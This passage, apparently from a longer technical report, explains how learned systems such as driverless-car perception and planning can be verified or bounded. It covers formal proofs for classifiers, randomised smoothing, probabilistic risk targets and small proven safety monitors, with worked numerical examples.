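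ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe "directly ahead and close" as a range of angles and distances, but nobody can describe a pedestrian in pixels that precisely. If such a description existed, a car could use it to detect pedestrians without a network.

Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually start from a labelled photograph and try to prove that no change up to some limit ε alters the label. This covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the same photograph. One CIFAR-10 classifier from the competition labels 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the 10,000 stay correctly labelled under any change of up to 2/255. Each proof is exact for its own picture, but the pictures are only a sample, so the 66.0% is still an estimate of how the classifier would do on others.

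Such limits leave out changes in the weather. The National Academies suggest training a second network to generate these changes and verifying the two networks together. The competition includes a small example in which a generator slants handwritten digits and a classifier reads them. Six verifiers settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. To do the same for fog, engineers would need evidence from real fog that the generator can produce every kind the car will meet.

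### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for a method that works on a network of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, then no change to the image smaller than

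σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, provided that p is more than one half. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

The system can't try every noisy copy, so it estimates p by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 1,000 copies all get the label "pedestrian". By the 3/p bound (where p is a failure rate), at most 3 in 1,000 of all possible copies would get a different label, with 95% confidence. The guaranteed size is 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.4. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, it would rise only to about 2.0.

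The assumptions behind the bound hold almost perfectly here. The tester chooses the noise, so its distribution is known and the draws are independent, and the network stays the same throughout. However, the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so a car would have to classify many noisy copies of every camera frame. Ordinary testing is still needed to measure how often the majority label is right on real roads, because smoothing can also guarantee a wrong label.

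### Proving that the risk is low enough

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that engineers should prove that a robot or driverless car fails rarely enough in use, rather than that it is safe in every scenario. They consider a proof for every scenario impractical in complex environments, and they also distrust simulated failure rates, which can be too low if the simulator is wrong. The proof would show that the failure rate is below θ, the highest risk that society will accept, and engineers would lower θ gradually as the system improved. The paper cites limits of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for aircraft. By the 3/p bound, 30,000 items without a failure would be enough to show that the robot meets its limit.

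The proposal also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can describe the weather with measured frequencies because it doesn't react to the car. For people, who do react, engineers could assume the worst behaviour that the law and common knowledge make plausible. They would then not have to predict exactly how pedestrians will treat a driverless car, but they would need to check the assumed limits against what pedestrians actually do.

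The target is sensible, but He and colleagues offer a research plan rather than a finished method. The failure rate depends on how often each scenario really occurs and how the real system behaves in it. A proof that takes both from a simulator applies only to the simulator, unless real tests can establish a limit on the simulator's error.

A partial proof could still save a great deal of testing. Suppose that engineers prove a car safe in every scenario within some set V. Then

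risk per mile = (departures from V per mile) × (share of departures that end in a death).

In the earlier formula for scenario-based testing, f × p + r, the proof would reduce r, the risk from unlisted situations, to zero. If the car leaves V once in 100,000 miles, its death rate is below the human rate if fewer than about 1.1 in 1,000 departures end in a death. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 2,750 representative runs without a death. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this arrangement, but nobody has yet defined a useful V for a car and proved it safe, because the proof would have to cover what the cameras recognise.

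### A small monitor around a large model

Engineers can also leave the large model unverified and prove properties of a small program, a monitor, that limits what the model may do. In a self-driving car, the learned planner proposes an action, and the monitor allows it only if a simple backup, such as full braking, could still keep the car safe afterwards. This resembles Littlewood's arrangement of a complex main system with a backup simple enough to prove correct.

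For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor might require a gap of at least

v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the gap is about 21 metres. A few lines of algebra prove that a car that starts braking at that distance will stop in time, however the planner works.

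The proof assumes that the brakes achieve 7 metres per second squared. If a wet road allows only 4, the car needs 31 metres to stop. The proof also assumes that the car has located the obstacle. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor lets the car drive on. Testing therefore still has to establish the braking figures, the delays and how often the sensors miss something. A separate sensor for the monitor would help to the extent that the two sensors don't fail together. The National Academies likewise warn that added safeguards may not fully make up for a learned component's failures of recognition.

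Some monitors are small neural networks. In one set of competition problems, a network marks the states from which a controlled machine can stay safe. The verifier tries to prove that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the machine never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the machines are described by two to six changing quantities. The best verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The proofs depend on equations for how the machine moves, so engineers have to check those equations against the real machine.

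A monitor for a language model is harder to specify. The competition includes two small sentence classifiers, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Their designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. A separate language model, which the verifier doesn't examine, turns each sentence into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The best verifiers proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes, and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. A developer would therefore still have to test the filter on sentences that people actually write.
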